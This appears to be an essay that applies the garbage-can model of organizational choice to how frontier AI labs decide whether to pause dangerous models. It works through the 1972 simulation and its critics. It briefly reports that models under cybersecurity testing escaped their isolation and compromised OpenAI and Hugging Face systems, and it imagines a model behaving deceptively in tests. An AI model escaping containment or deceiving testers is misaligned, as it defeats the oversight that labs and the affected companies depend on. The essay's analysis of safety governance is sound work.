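# The Garbage-Can Model of Organizational Choice Applied to Frontier AI Companies

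## The model and the question it raises about a pause

The garbage-can model is a theory of how organizations make decisions. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) proposed it in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, based on then-recent studies of how universities govern themselves. They argued that in some organizations, some of the time, a decision depends heavily on which problems, proposals and people happen to come together when the organization has to decide.

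Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Suppose one of them had strong evidence that a model it was building was dangerous. The theory raises the question of whether that evidence would determine if the company paused, or whether the outcome would depend on which meeting came next and who attended.

The first answer rests on a familiar picture of decision-making. When an occasion for choosing arises, people draw up alternatives, work out the consequences of each, compare those consequences with their objectives, and choose. In a lab, testers would measure what a model can do, managers would list the options (release it, restrict it, hold it back, stop training it), and somebody would pick the option with the best expected result. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, follows this pattern. It starts from one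 developer's discovery of a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities and addresses how the developers could then coordinate a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made a promise that follows the same pattern when he wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. The promise doesn't specify who in the company would have to lose that belief, or on what occasion the loss would lead to an instruction to stop.

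Formal tools exist for deciding this way. Decision trees lay out a sequence of choices with a value on each branch, and multi-criteria analysis weights competing aims and compares the options on all of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the suitability of these tools for frontier AI is largely untested, and rates cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. People can weigh evidence sensibly without a formal method, but the ordinary picture is currently more an ideal for these companies than a description of how they decide.

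Cohen and colleagues thought the picture often described poorly what organizations do. They compared an occasion for making a decision, not the organization as a whole, to a garbage can into which people throw problems and solutions as they come up. What a can holds depends on which other cans are available, how the cans are labeled, what people are currently throwing away, and how quickly someone empties the can.

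A hypothetical lab holds a monthly launch review, and on the third of the month a tester finds that a model behaves deceptively. If the review was on the second, it approved the release before anyone there had heard of the problem. If the review is on the fourth and the tester's manager attends, the problem comes up and may stop the launch. But if that review is already full, with a pricing dispute and a shortage of computing power to settle, the manager may agree to take the problem to a security meeting the following week. The review then approves the release, leaving the security meeting no release decision to make. The evidence is the same in all three cases, and the outcomes can differ without anyone being careless or dishonest.

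### Where the idea came from

Olsen later traced the model in part to a search for a new dean at the University of California, Irvine, in the late 1960s, which all three authors witnessed. Professors would attend one meeting and miss the next because they were traveling. March was the sitting dean, and the committee mistook his silence for a lack of support for the applicants. It appointed none of the candidates, and its head became dean. Olsen concluded that people's limited time had mattered more than whether they were reasonable.

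The 1972 paper rests on seven studies from 1970 to 1972, all of universities. Three were by Olsen or by Cohen and March, so a considerable part of the evidence came from the authors' own fieldwork. They acknowledged the focus on one kind of institution, writing that if the model applied anywhere, it applied to a university.

### Organized anarchies

Cohen and colleagues called the setting of their model an "organized anarchy", and gave it three properties.

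The first is unclear preferences. The organization's aims are too inconsistent for an observer to work out from them what it should choose, and its members find out what they want partly by acting. A family may book a seaside holiday and learn only there that most of them wanted quiet. Amodei describes a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because leading gives the company more power to pull others toward safer practice but also speeds up the whole field. A company that wants both to lead and to avoid hastening the race cannot tell from its aims what to do with a model that is strong and somewhat worrying.

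The second is unclear technology, where "technology" means the methods by which an organization gets its results. Teachers, for example, know that most of their pupils learn to read but disagree about which part of the teaching is responsible. When members do not understand their own methods, they rely on trial and error and on what they have learned from past accidents. OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is a fairly clear example of learning from an accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By the following month, OpenAI was preparing to rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety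 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Fluid participation is the third property. People vary in how much time and effort they give to a matter, and the group that decides it changes from one occasion to the next. Two recent changes at Anthropic look similar. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that it also gave outside evaluators access much like an employee's. This access blurs the line between insiders and outsiders. Both examples are imperfect because management planned the changes, whereas Cohen and colleagues had in mind deciders who change capriciously, depending on what else they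 have to do that day.

The 1972 definition covers "organizations-or decision situations", so it can apply to a single kind of decision within a company. A lab can run its payroll and data centers with clear aims and well-understood methods, and be an organized anarchy only when it has to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to train further. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the three properties characterize any organization in part and for part of the time, and that a theory of them will account for a portion of what almost any organization does. They expected the properties to be most conspicuous in public, educational and illegitimate organizations. They also thought that nobody should try to remove the conditions that produce the garbage-can process in some settings, including pure research, which has some relevance to companies that are partly research institutes.

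### The four streams

In the garbage-can model, a decision in an organized anarchy results when four streams meet. Cohen and colleagues described organizations as "choices looking for problems" and solutions as looking for questions. The language is figurative, since people carry the problems and solutions, but it conveys the intended reversal of the usual order, in which the problem comes first.

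Problems are concerns that occupy the attention of people inside or outside the organization, such as pay, status, careers, family, ideology, or a crisis in the news. Residents who meet to choose a roofing contractor may end up arguing about parking. In a lab, a problem might be a researcher's suspicion that a model conceals what it is doing, a customer's complaint about price, or a demand from protesters. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

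A solution is somebody's product, and it may exist before the problem it ends up solving. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of computers: when a firm needs help with its payroll, people with computers to offer are already looking for uses for them. Levine's *In defense of institutions as “garbage cans”* imagines a professor who always wants a new post in the same field and, over the years, presents it as the answer to one need after another. Similarly, a team at an AI lab might build a monitoring tool and recommend it first against misuse, later against models that escape their test environments, and later still to satisfy an auditor.

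Participants come and go, and "every entrance is an exit somewhere else". A surgeon misses the hospital's budget committee because an operation runs long. The head of security who would have objected to a launch may spend that week dealing with a break-in. Whether the launch goes ahead can therefore depend on an event unrelated to it.

Choice opportunities, the "garbage cans" in the model's name, are occasions when people expect an organization to make a decision, such as signing a contract, filling a post or spending a budget before the year ends. In an AI lab, the obvious ones are board meetings, launch reviews and the scheduled start of a large training run.

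Cohen and colleagues treated the four streams as independent of one another, while conceding that they are not completely so. The model's application to a pause depends mostly on this simplification. The protesters at Anthropic presumably picked the day of the share listing because the press would be there, so a choice opportunity attracted a problem. It matters more whether a problem can create a choice opportunity. If strong evidence of danger reliably causes someone to call an emergency meeting, with the right people in the room and the authority to stop the work, then the calendar hardly matters. The garbage-can account has explanatory force only where a warning must wait for an occasion that exists for some other reason, or must compete there with other business. Whether this is true of a given lab is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a spectacular breach and a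 worrying but ambiguous test result.

### From universities to AI companies

Researchers have applied the model well beyond universities. The University of Oslo's notice of *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (2012), a volume marking the model's fortieth anniversary, mentions applications to new problems and settings. But no published study appears to apply the model to frontier AI companies, so sorting events at OpenAI and Anthropic into its properties and streams is a matter of interpretation. That interpretation relies on what the companies and the press have made public, whereas the original theory drew on field studies of committees at work.

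The nearest thing to an application is Ethan Mollick's *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage*, published on One Useful Thing in July 2025, which discusses the model in relation to companies that adopt AI rather than frontier AI companies. Mollick describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own company operated and found duplicated work and outputs that nobody used. He argues that such undocumented processes make AI hard to introduce, because conventional automation needs clear rules. He then asks whether agents trained only on good results might learn to handle these processes on their own, and leaves the question open.

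Mollick uses "garbage can" mainly for tangled and unrecorded ways of working. The 1972 claim is narrower and concerns who and what is present when a choice falls due. A lab could document all its processes and still make a launch decision on a day when the chief critic was away. Mollick also warns that the view is easy to take too far, since organizations do have structures and decision-makers that matter. Cohen and colleagues would have agreed, as their theory includes rules about who may take part in which choices and which problems may be raised in them.

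### Three kinds of pause

A pause here means a deliberate stop or delay, which a lab can apply at three points. It can pause training, which stops work on a new model or on improvements to an existing one. It can pause internal use, which bars staff from using a finished model or limits how they use it. Or it can pause release, which keeps the model from customers. Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties, as Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*.

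Pauses in pretraining, public release and internal use are easy to confuse. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which Johnson reported as a delay to the model's public release and a limit on its use by employees. But the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* applies the six weeks to pretraining, the first stage of making a model. Amodei separately described a pause in the general release of new frontier models and an earlier delay to the full internal use of one. The distinction matters because OpenAI attributes the July breach primarily to a research model that only its own staff could use, and a pause in release would not have affected that model.

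Even a pause in one activity can be partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller runs continued when OpenAI halted some training that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* lists a restriction on internal testing as a separate measure.

In the garbage-can model, the three kinds of pause are three different choice opportunities, probably with different people at each. The release decision is the best documented. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Under the 2025 text, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on deployment after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The group can endorse the deployment,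 ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The reviewers credited OpenAI with stating who decides and on what basis, and asked for more clarity about when decisions happen and whether the company revisits them. OpenAI's revisions to its rules may since have changed this arrangement.

One has to reason about the other two kinds from the nature of the work. A training run begins when somebody commits a large block of computing power to it, and the people who plan research and manage the hardware are likely to dominate the discussion about doing so. Internal use may begin without a meeting, because there is no customer or launch date and a team just gets access. The launch review, which has the most explicit rules, comes last, after the company has trained the model and usually after its staff have started using it. A warning that reaches only that review can stop the public release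 but leave the model in daily use inside the company.

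## How the 1972 simulation turns timing into outcomes

Cohen and colleagues also wrote their theory as a computer program. Problems and occasions for deciding enter an imaginary organization on a fixed timetable, participants spend effort on them, and the program records which choices the organization makes and which problems it solves. The program is much cruder than the theory, but it is simple enough to work through with pencil and paper. Doing so shows how a warning that comes one step late can fail to affect a decision.

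### What goes into a run

A run lasts 20 periods, which could stand for days or weeks. Ten participants are present throughout. One choice opportunity ("choice" for short) and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, for a total of ten choices and 20 problems. Nothing new enters after that, so the organization has ten periods to clear whatever is left.

Participants supply energy, the model's measure of attention, and problems require it. Together the ten participants supply 5.5 units a period. In one version of the organization, each supplies 0.55. In two others, the amounts range from 0.1 to 1.0, with the most senior people supplying the least in one and the most in the other. The program multiplies the total by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 because only part of the effort produces results. That leaves 3.3 effective units a period, or 66 over the whole run.

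This coefficient is the simulation's only representation of the stream of solutions. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, point out that a constant coefficient amounts to a single solution that the organization uses for everything. Cohen and colleagues also tried a coefficient that fell to 0.1 and then recovered. Their conclusions held, but they tested this variation with only one timetable.

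Every problem in a given run requires the same energy, which is 1.1 units under light load, 2.2 under moderate load and 3.3 under heavy load. The 20 problems together therefore need 22, 44 or 66 units. The net energy load, or "load", is this total minus the 66 units of effective energy available, which gives −44, −22 or 0. Even under heavy load the participants could in principle solve every problem, and under light load they have three times the energy they need. If problems remain unsolved under light load, the reason cannot be a shortage of total energy.

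Two tables of ones and zeros hold the organization's rules. The access structure has a row for each problem and a column for each choice, with a 1 wherever people may raise that problem at that choice. The decision structure does the same for participants and choices. Cohen and colleagues tried three patterns for each:

- In an unsegmented structure every entry is 1, so any problem can come up anywhere and anyone can take part in anything.
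- In a specialized structure each choice admits only two problems, or only one participant, and these have no other choice to go to.
- In a hierarchical structure problems, participants and choices have ranks. The two top problems can reach all ten choices, and the two lowest can reach only the least important one. The most important choice therefore admits just two problems, while the least important admits all 20. Participants follow the same pattern, with one person at each rank.

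In a lab with hierarchical access, staff could raise a suspected escape from a test environment at a board meeting, a launch review or a team meeting, but they could raise a complaint about office software only at the team meeting. In a lab with specialized access, staff might be able to raise safety concerns about a model only at that model's release review.

### The rules

In each period the program first adds the new choice and the new problems. It then assigns every unsolved problem to a choice, assigns every participant to a choice, totals the energy at each choice, and closes each choice that has received enough.

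To define "enough", let r be the energy that each problem requires, n(t) the number of problems attached to a choice in period t, and E(t) the effective energy that participants have spent on that choice since it opened. The organization makes the choice in the first period in which

E(t) ≥ r × n(t)

Fioretti and Lomi take the same condition from a line of the original Fortran code. The energy on the left side accumulates and never falls, while the requirement on the right covers only the problems attached at that moment, so it can suddenly drop to zero. A committee that has spent two days on three objections can therefore finish either by working for two more days or by having somebody take the objections elsewhere.

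Each participant gives all their energy for a period to one choice, the one closest to a decision among those they may join. The closest choice is the one with the smallest energy deficit, r × n(t) − E(t), at the end of the previous period, counting the energy that other participants have contributed. The program likewise assigns each problem to the accessible choice with the smallest deficit, counting the requirements of the other problems there.

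*Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012) links the participants' rule to short-sighted behavior, in which people look for whatever is nearest to completion and ignore the future and other people's intentions. Many employees with one free hour would go to the meeting that can finish its business. The rule is odder for problems, which do not move by themselves, but the person who brings a problem wants a hearing and may sensibly prefer a short agenda to a crowded one.

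Participants differ only in their energy and in which choices they may join. Each participant's energy stays constant across periods, so the theory's "fluid participation" appears here only as movement from one choice to another. A security expert with unique knowledge counts for no more than a colleague with the same energy. If the hypothetical head of security missed the launch review to deal with a break-in, the review in the program would lose only a fraction of a unit of energy.

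The decision condition also separates three styles of decision:

- **Decision by resolution:** the condition holds while n(t) is above zero. Participants have worked through the problems attached to the choice.
- **Decision by oversight:** the condition holds with n(t) at zero, and no problem has ever been attached to the choice. "Oversight" here means a failure to notice, never supervision.
- **Decision by flight:** the condition holds with n(t) at zero, but problems were attached earlier and have since moved to another choice, unsolved.

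Cohen and colleagues count a resolution when some problems leave and participants solve the rest, which slightly exaggerates how common resolution is. They also track latent problems, which someone in the organization has recognized but which don't belong to any open choice.

### One release review, three outcomes

This example uses a hypothetical lab with numbers from the program. Six people can take part in a release review, as with the sixth-ranked choice in the hierarchical decision structure. Each supplies 0.55 units, so together they contribute 1.98 effective units a period (6 × 0.55 × 0.6). Load is moderate, and each safety concern requires 2.2 units. At first, no other meeting is open to these people.

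The program records that an organization made a choice but not what it chose, so reading an outcome as "release" or "pause" is an interpretation. When a review closes without dealing with any concern, the natural reading is that the release goes ahead. When the participants have resolved a concern, the result could be a repair, a delay, or approval after the concern turned out to be harmless.

Suppose first that a tester reports a concern before the review opens. The concern stays latent until the review opens, then attaches to it. By the end of the first period the participants have spent 1.98 units, just short of the 2.2 they need. By the end of the second they have spent 3.96, so the review closes by resolution and the surplus 1.76 units are wasted.

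If the same concern arrives one period after the review opens, it is too late. No problem is attached to the review in the first period, so the requirement is zero. The 1.98 units the participants have spent exceed it, and the review closes at once by oversight. When the concern arrives, no choice is open. The program never reopens a closed choice, so the concern stays latent until another meeting it can reach begins. If the concern had arrived in the same period as the review, it would have been in time, because the program places problems before it checks for decisions.

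In the third case, three concerns are waiting when the review opens, and together they require 6.6 units. After one period the participants have spent 1.98. If no other meeting opened, they would resolve all three concerns in the fourth period, when their total would reach 7.92. But at the start of the second period a security meeting opens, which the concerns and the six participants can all reach. For each concern, the other two require 4.4 units at the review, and the participants have supplied 1.98, which leaves a deficit of 2.42. The new meeting has a deficit of zero, so the program moves all three concerns there, and the six participants go too. The review now has no problems and 1.98 units of past effort, so it closes by flight, and the release goes ahead with no participants at the review.

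Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) found this movement in a block when they reran the program for *Recycling the Garbage Can*, and critics have attacked it. In the example, it also delays the participants, because the energy they spent at the review does not carry over to the security meeting. They have to start again there, and they resolve the concerns in the fifth period, three periods after the release.

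A lone concern would have stayed at the review, because with no other problems there, the review was already the closest to a decision. The two additional concerns made the review crowded enough for the concerns to leave, so in this case more evidence of trouble led to a release with none of the concerns resolved.

The outcome of the third case also depends on when the security meeting opens. If it opens one period later, the participants have spent 3.96 units on the review, and the deficit from any one concern's position is 0.44. Under Cohen and colleagues' written rule, the concerns still leave, because the new meeting's deficit of zero is smaller than 0.44. Their published code, however, gives each new choice a provisional requirement of 1.1 units, so the concerns stay. The six participants spend a period disposing of the empty security meeting, then return to the review and resolve all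 three concerns in the fifth period. In a later reconstruction, Modeling Commons' *Garbage can model*, new choices start at zero, so the concerns would leave. If the meeting opens in the second period, the result is flight under the written rule and in both programs.

### Results of the 324 runs

Cohen and colleagues simulated 81 kinds of organization, one for each combination of three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three distributions of energy. They ran each kind with four combinations of entry times, for a total of 324 runs. On average, the organizations made all but 1.0 of their ten choices, so they would have looked productive to an outsider who counted decisions, but they left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved.

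Only 40 percent of choices resolved any problem. The share varied a good deal with load and with the access structure, as the figures from Cohen and colleagues show:

| Share of choices that resolve problems | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Moderate load | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Heavy load | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
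| All loads | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Specialized access does best because it rules out flight. A problem with only one choice open to it has to stay there until participants solve it. If that choice has not yet opened or has already closed, the problem stays latent, attached to no choice. Cohen and colleagues found that restricting access reduced the number of unresolved problems under discussion, but lengthened the time problems spent latent and usually the time decisions took. Restricting who could decide reduced latency but left more unresolved problems under discussion and slowed decisions. No structure they tried solved problems fast enough to keep both conflict and latency low.

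Simple arithmetic explains much of why the figure for unsegmented access under moderate load is only 0.04. Cohen and colleagues represented a small, rich college as an organization with both structures unsegmented and the most energy at the top. Under light load, it made every decision by resolution. The two new problems each period needed a total of 2.2 units of energy and the participants supplied 3.3, so they cleared both problems on arrival. Under moderate load, only the difficulty of the problems changed. The two problems now needed 4.4 units, so a backlog formed in the first period, and the college then made no decisions by resolution.

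The apparent recovery to 0.35 under heavy load is less reliable. Smarzhevskiy rebuilt the original code in Excel and found that the system behaves unstably under heavy load when both structures are unsegmented.

Across all structures, the share of choices made by flight or oversight rose from 0.45 under light load to 0.70 under moderate load, then fell to 0.64 under heavy load. The total time the ten choices stayed open rose with each increase in load, from 19.5 periods to 32.9 and then 46.1. Under heavier load, participants also switched choices more often, and problems tended to move with them. Cohen and colleagues expected people in such an organization to feel that they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results.

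Load hardly affected simulated organizations that combined unsegmented access, where any problem could come up in any decision, with specialized decisions, where a single person made each choice. These organizations made virtually every decision put to them, used little of anyone's energy and solved virtually no problems. A lab in which any employee may raise any worry with any manager, and each manager signs off alone, has much the same formal rules.

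The results for important choices, those with the highest rank, are the most relevant to a release decision. In the runs with a hierarchy of access or of decision-makers, the organizations used flight or oversight to make 86% of the important choices that arrived early and 65% of those that arrived late. For unimportant choices, the shares were 54% for early arrivals and 60% for late ones.

One reason may be that the access matrix for a hierarchy lets only two of the 20 problems ever reach the top choice. If that choice opens in the first period, when two problems have entered, and the order of entry is random, there is about a four in five chance that neither can reach it. The organization then makes its most important choice immediately and by oversight. OpenAI's 2025 deployment rule left the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, which resembles the top of such a hierarchy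 in how few people decide. The rule does not establish whether only a few problems can reach that decision.

Important choices also stalled somewhat more often. The share left unmade was 14 percent for the three most important choices, 12 percent for the three least important, and 5 percent for the four in between. Fioretti and Lomi, who rebuilt the model with independently moving agents, did not reproduce that pattern. They did confirm that the most important choices are the least likely to solve problems, so this finding is more likely than the stalling pattern to reflect the theory rather than one program. The practical effect of a stalled choice depends on whether a lab launches or waits by default.

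### Seriousness counts only as difficulty or rank

The program has no variable for how much harm a problem could do. Every problem in a run requires the same energy, so no run included both serious and trivial problems.

A problem's energy requirement represents how hard the problem is to settle, so a larger number would not represent a more dangerous model. Investigators may need an afternoon to establish that a model broke out of its test environment, and months to decide whether a faint irregularity in its answers means anything. A larger requirement would also delay the decision. If the lone concern in the release review required 4.4 units instead of 2.2, the six participants would need three periods instead of two. The review would be further from a decision during that time, and participants who had another meeting to go to would be more likely to leave.

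The other way to represent a problem's seriousness is its rank in the access structure. A high-ranking problem can come up at more choices, but its rank doesn't keep a choice open, bring in the right people or cause a new meeting. Wider access also gives the problem more opportunities for flight, meaning that it leaves one choice for another.

Under hierarchical access, important problems had an advantage only if they arrived late. The simulated organizations solved 46% of the important problems that arrived early and 48% of the unimportant ones. Among problems in the second half of the queue, they solved 44% of the important ones but only 25% of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues concluded that important problems are more likely to be solved than unimportant ones, and early problems more likely than late ones, but nearly all of the difference in their figures comes from the low rate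 for late, unimportant problems. Fioretti and Lomi's version of the model did not confirm that important problems get solved first.

The simulation also assumes that participants supply 5.5 units of energy per period whatever enters the organization, which limits what it can show about a pause. Real employees who learn of something frightening can cancel other meetings, work through the weekend and call in colleagues. Because Cohen and colleagues fixed the supply of energy, no warning in the simulation could attract extra effort by being serious, so their results cannot serve as evidence that bad timing defeats a serious warning. The runs do show, more narrowly, that if people's attention does not respond to seriousness, timing and access rules are enough to produce releases that leave known problems unsolved.

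### Four timetables

The simulation's 324 runs mostly vary the organization and use only four timetables. Cohen and colleagues made the timetables by combining two random orders of entry for the choices with two for the problems. Ten choices can enter in more than 3.6 million orders, and 20 problems can enter in pairs in more than two quadrillion. In every run, one choice and two problems entered in each of the first ten periods, so no run included a quiet month followed by a rush of problems in the week of a launch.

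The main tables pool the four timetables, which hides how much their results differed. The difference can be worked out by hand for one organization, a large, rich university in good times, which Cohen and colleagues represented by light load, specialized access and unsegmented decisions. All ten participants can attend each choice as it opens, and their 3.3 units of energy cover the 2.2 that its two problems could require. Each choice therefore closes in the period in which it opens. A problem is solved if it has arrived by then, and otherwise remains latent for the rest of the run.

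Applying that test to the four printed timetables gives 7, 7, 7 and 6 resolutions out of ten choices. The average proportion, 0.675, matches the 0.68 that Cohen and colleagues report. The number of problems solved is 10, 13, 12 and 10 out of 20. The third problem on the list is solved under two timetables but not the other two, although its difficulty, its rank and the people available are the same in all four. In this organization, only the order of arrival determines whether a problem is solved, as in the second case of the release review but on a larger scale.

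Knudsen and colleagues tested more entry sequences. They built a close replica of the program, reduced it to four participants, eight choices and 16 problems, and varied only the entry sequence, at random. The organization solved 2.64 problems on average, with a range of 2 to 6. The share of choices made by flight or oversight ranged from 0.43 to 0.67. Timing alone could triple the number of problems solved, though even the best sequence left ten of the 16 unsolved.

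How much timing matters also depends on the access rules. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of “garbage can model” using multi agent simulator*, reconstructed the simulation so that users could watch it run, and found that decisions depended on timing under the hierarchical structure. Under the unsegmented structure, participants, and occasionally problems, moved together and their combinations did not change. Earlier studies had assumed that the unsegmented structure was the one where timing governed decisions. Inamizu's result is unsurprising given the program's rules, because when every problem has the same requirement and the same access, changing the order in which they arrive has little effect beyond relabeling them. Order begins to matter when some problems can be raised only at some meetings, and most companies restrict access in this way.

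The 1972 program is also deterministic within any one timetable, so running it twice gives the same result. Glynn, Greve and Rao, in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, respond to that criticism by letting problems arrive at random and wait in a queue for the next free person. Their basic version leaves out separate meetings, so it cannot show a warning missing a particular review, but it does show how the role of chance grows with load. Let u be the share of the organization's capacity that incoming problems use up. When u is close to 1, the average time from a problem's arrival to its solution is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − u), and so is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual cases scatter around the average. Moving from 90 to 95 percent of capacity about doubles both, so two identical warnings can wait for very different lengths of time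 in a nearly full organization. Glynn and colleagues also find that if staff drop problems that have waited too long, the queue moves faster but staff solve fewer problems.

Some outcomes can be predicted even when arrivals are random. In *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, Bendor and Shotts (2012) built three models with chance in them and found that behavior could be quite chaotic in the short run but still follow systematic patterns. Those patterns depended on how far people's preferences conflicted, where their attention went and how prone they were to error. A lab's behavior could therefore be fairly predictable over fifty releases even if any single release is hard to predict.

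## Whether the model survives testing

The 1972 results come from a simulation built on a handful of rules that Cohen and colleagues chose. Another program based on the same verbal theory might have produced different results, and real organizations might resemble neither program. Friedberg recalled in *La théorie des organisations et la question de l'anarchie organisée* that the 1972 article set off passionate debates and many further simulations. But in 2001 Bendor and colleagues complained that nobody had yet assessed the theory systematically, and they set out to do so.

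### The lockstep objection

Bendor and colleagues criticized both the verbal theory and the program, arguing that the verbal theory is not an adequate foundation for scientific progress. Knudsen and colleagues, who are friendlier to the model, similarly say that the theory assumes so little about how people behave that it fits a very broad range of conduct, and that supporters and critics have both tended to see in it what they wanted to find. If a lab releases a model despite a warning, a believer in the theory can say that the warning didn't reach the right meeting. If the lab holds the model back, the believer can say that the warning happened to reach it. Because the theory can explain either decision afterwards, it could not have predicted which one the lab would make.

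Olsen replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2001). He pointed out that the 1972 paper had offered "a" model and not a general theory. This is fair, since the paper claimed to describe only some organizations, some of the time. But if the simulation is only one illustration of a looser set of ideas, then flaws in its code do little to weaken those ideas, and its results do little to support them. Anyone who applies the model to a company also has to specify beforehand which decisions it covers, because otherwise any decision that doesn't fit can be excluded afterward and the model can never be shown to be wrong.

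When Bendor and colleagues reran the simulation, they found that its participants move together because a rule sends each of them to the choice closest to a decision. If ten participants may attend any meeting, they all compare the same figures in the same way and pick the same meeting. Problems tend to move together too. The verbal theory describes chance encounters among independent streams, but the simulation often contains a single group moving from choice to choice. Bendor and colleagues concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible.

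In the verbal theory, a decision by flight might mean that one awkward problem leaves a committee, which could then settle the others. Fioretti and Lomi explain in their account of the criticism that the program moves problems as a block, so they all leave together. The participants leave in the same period, so the decision is, oddly, made with no one present, as in the hypothetical release review.

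Olsen defended the crowding as realistic, arguing that members of organizations often move from one occasion to the next, meeting the same problems repeatedly without solving them. But Cohen and colleagues had reported this recurrence as one of their main results, and Fioretti and Lomi rightly object that a pattern cannot be a finding if the programmers put it there. Olsen also explained that energy stands for attention, which makes the empty room a little less strange, since members of a committee may study a contract for two days, move on, and leave the chair to sign it. But in the program, the attention that people gave to objections they never answered also counts toward approving the contract once those objections have moved elsewhere.

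The damage from lockstep movement depends on the access rules. Knudsen and colleagues note that problems migrate together when every problem can go to every choice. Specialized access prevents this migration, so the criticism applies most to the open organizations that solved almost nothing under moderate load. It does not apply to the example worked by hand from the four timetables, where only one choice was open at a time and problems went unsolved only because they arrived late.

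Another criticism matters more for a pause. Because the streams are independent, the model's decision-makers appear, in Fioretti and Lomi's summary, completely uninterested in the decisions they take. No participant in the program prefers one outcome to another. At an AI company, a safety researcher who wants a release delayed would skip three easy meetings to attend the difficult one. A product manager who wants it approved might schedule the review for a day when that researcher is away, so that attendance would decide the outcome, but not by chance.

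Bendor and colleagues found that many of the original problems had grown worse as March and Olsen extended the theory to political institutions. They called for the theory to be fundamentally overhauled, though not abandoned. Fioretti and Lomi tried to overhaul the simulation.

### A rebuild with independent agents

Fioretti and Lomi accepted the technical criticism and wrote a new program that stays closer to the verbal theory. Participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are four separate populations that move at random over a grid. When a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the program records a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the program multiplies the participants' ability by the solution's efficiency and compares the product with the problem's difficulty. If the product is large enough, the program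 records a decision by resolution; otherwise everyone on the square is stuck until an opportunity carries a problem away. In this version, flight means only that removal, and most flights lead to no immediate decision.

The standard run lasts 200 steps, with 100 participants, 100 solutions, 200 opportunities and 400 problems. Each participant has an ability of 1 and each problem a difficulty of 1.5, so solving a problem takes at least two participants. Fioretti and Lomi averaged their results over 100 runs.

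The simulation reproduced five of the eight conclusions listed from the 1972 paper. Organizations still made most of their decisions by oversight and did worse when problems were harder. Many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, participants kept meeting the same problems, and the fewest problems were solved on the most important occasions. The simulation did not reproduce the three conclusions about which choices stall, whether important problems get solved first, and how the effects of different structures combine.

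The reasons for the agreement are less reassuring than the score of five out of eight. Oversight dominates in the rebuild because three wandering elements land on the same square more often than four do. In the 1972 program, choices closed without solving anything because the problems had arrived too late or had moved elsewhere together. Two such different mechanisms give the same result, which is some evidence for it. However, the new mechanism assumes that nobody brings a problem to a meeting on purpose, whereas a tester with alarming results would deliberately take them to a launch review.

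The finding that people keep meeting the same problems also needs careful reading. In runs set up to measure repetition, 63 percent of participants' encounters with problems were with ones they had already met, compared with 13 percent for opportunities and just over 15 percent for solutions. Fioretti and Lomi count one repeat for each flight, then divide by all encounters of that type. A decision by oversight involves an opportunity and a solution but no problem, so it adds only to those two totals, which lowers their percentages. The three percentages imply about 1.7 flights and eight decisions by oversight for every resolution, so the 63 percent mostly reflects how rarely participants solved problems. Still, the repetition emerged without being programmed in, so the rebuild supports Olsen's point in a way the original code could not.

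Specialized access did best in the 1972 results, but in the rebuild both hierarchical and specialized access sharply increased the number of unsolved problems. The difference probably comes from how problems move. In the rebuild they move at random, so a problem seldom reaches the one choice open to it. In the 1972 program, a problem with only one possible choice goes straight there as soon as that choice is open. The results for a lab that gives each safety concern a single designated review would therefore depend on whether somebody has the job of taking the concern there, a role that neither program includes.

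Fioretti and Lomi attribute the poor record of important occasions to the rules of admission, which probably explain it in the 1972 program too. They also take the result to suggest that top managers decide by oversight while people on the shop floor solve problems. But the simulation doesn't model how executives think. If a lab's staff can bring any concern to the chief executive's release decision, there is little reason left to expect that decision to be made by oversight.

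*Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2010) describes a later version in which members can pass difficult problems to colleagues as well as postpone them. Most decisions again solved no problem, but this selfish behavior did not necessarily harm the organization. According to CoMSES, a library of computational models, the latest release of the code corrects how several agents take part in one decision and changes how importance is assigned to opportunities. The general pattern is therefore safer to rely on than the exact figures from 2008.

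### People in place of the program

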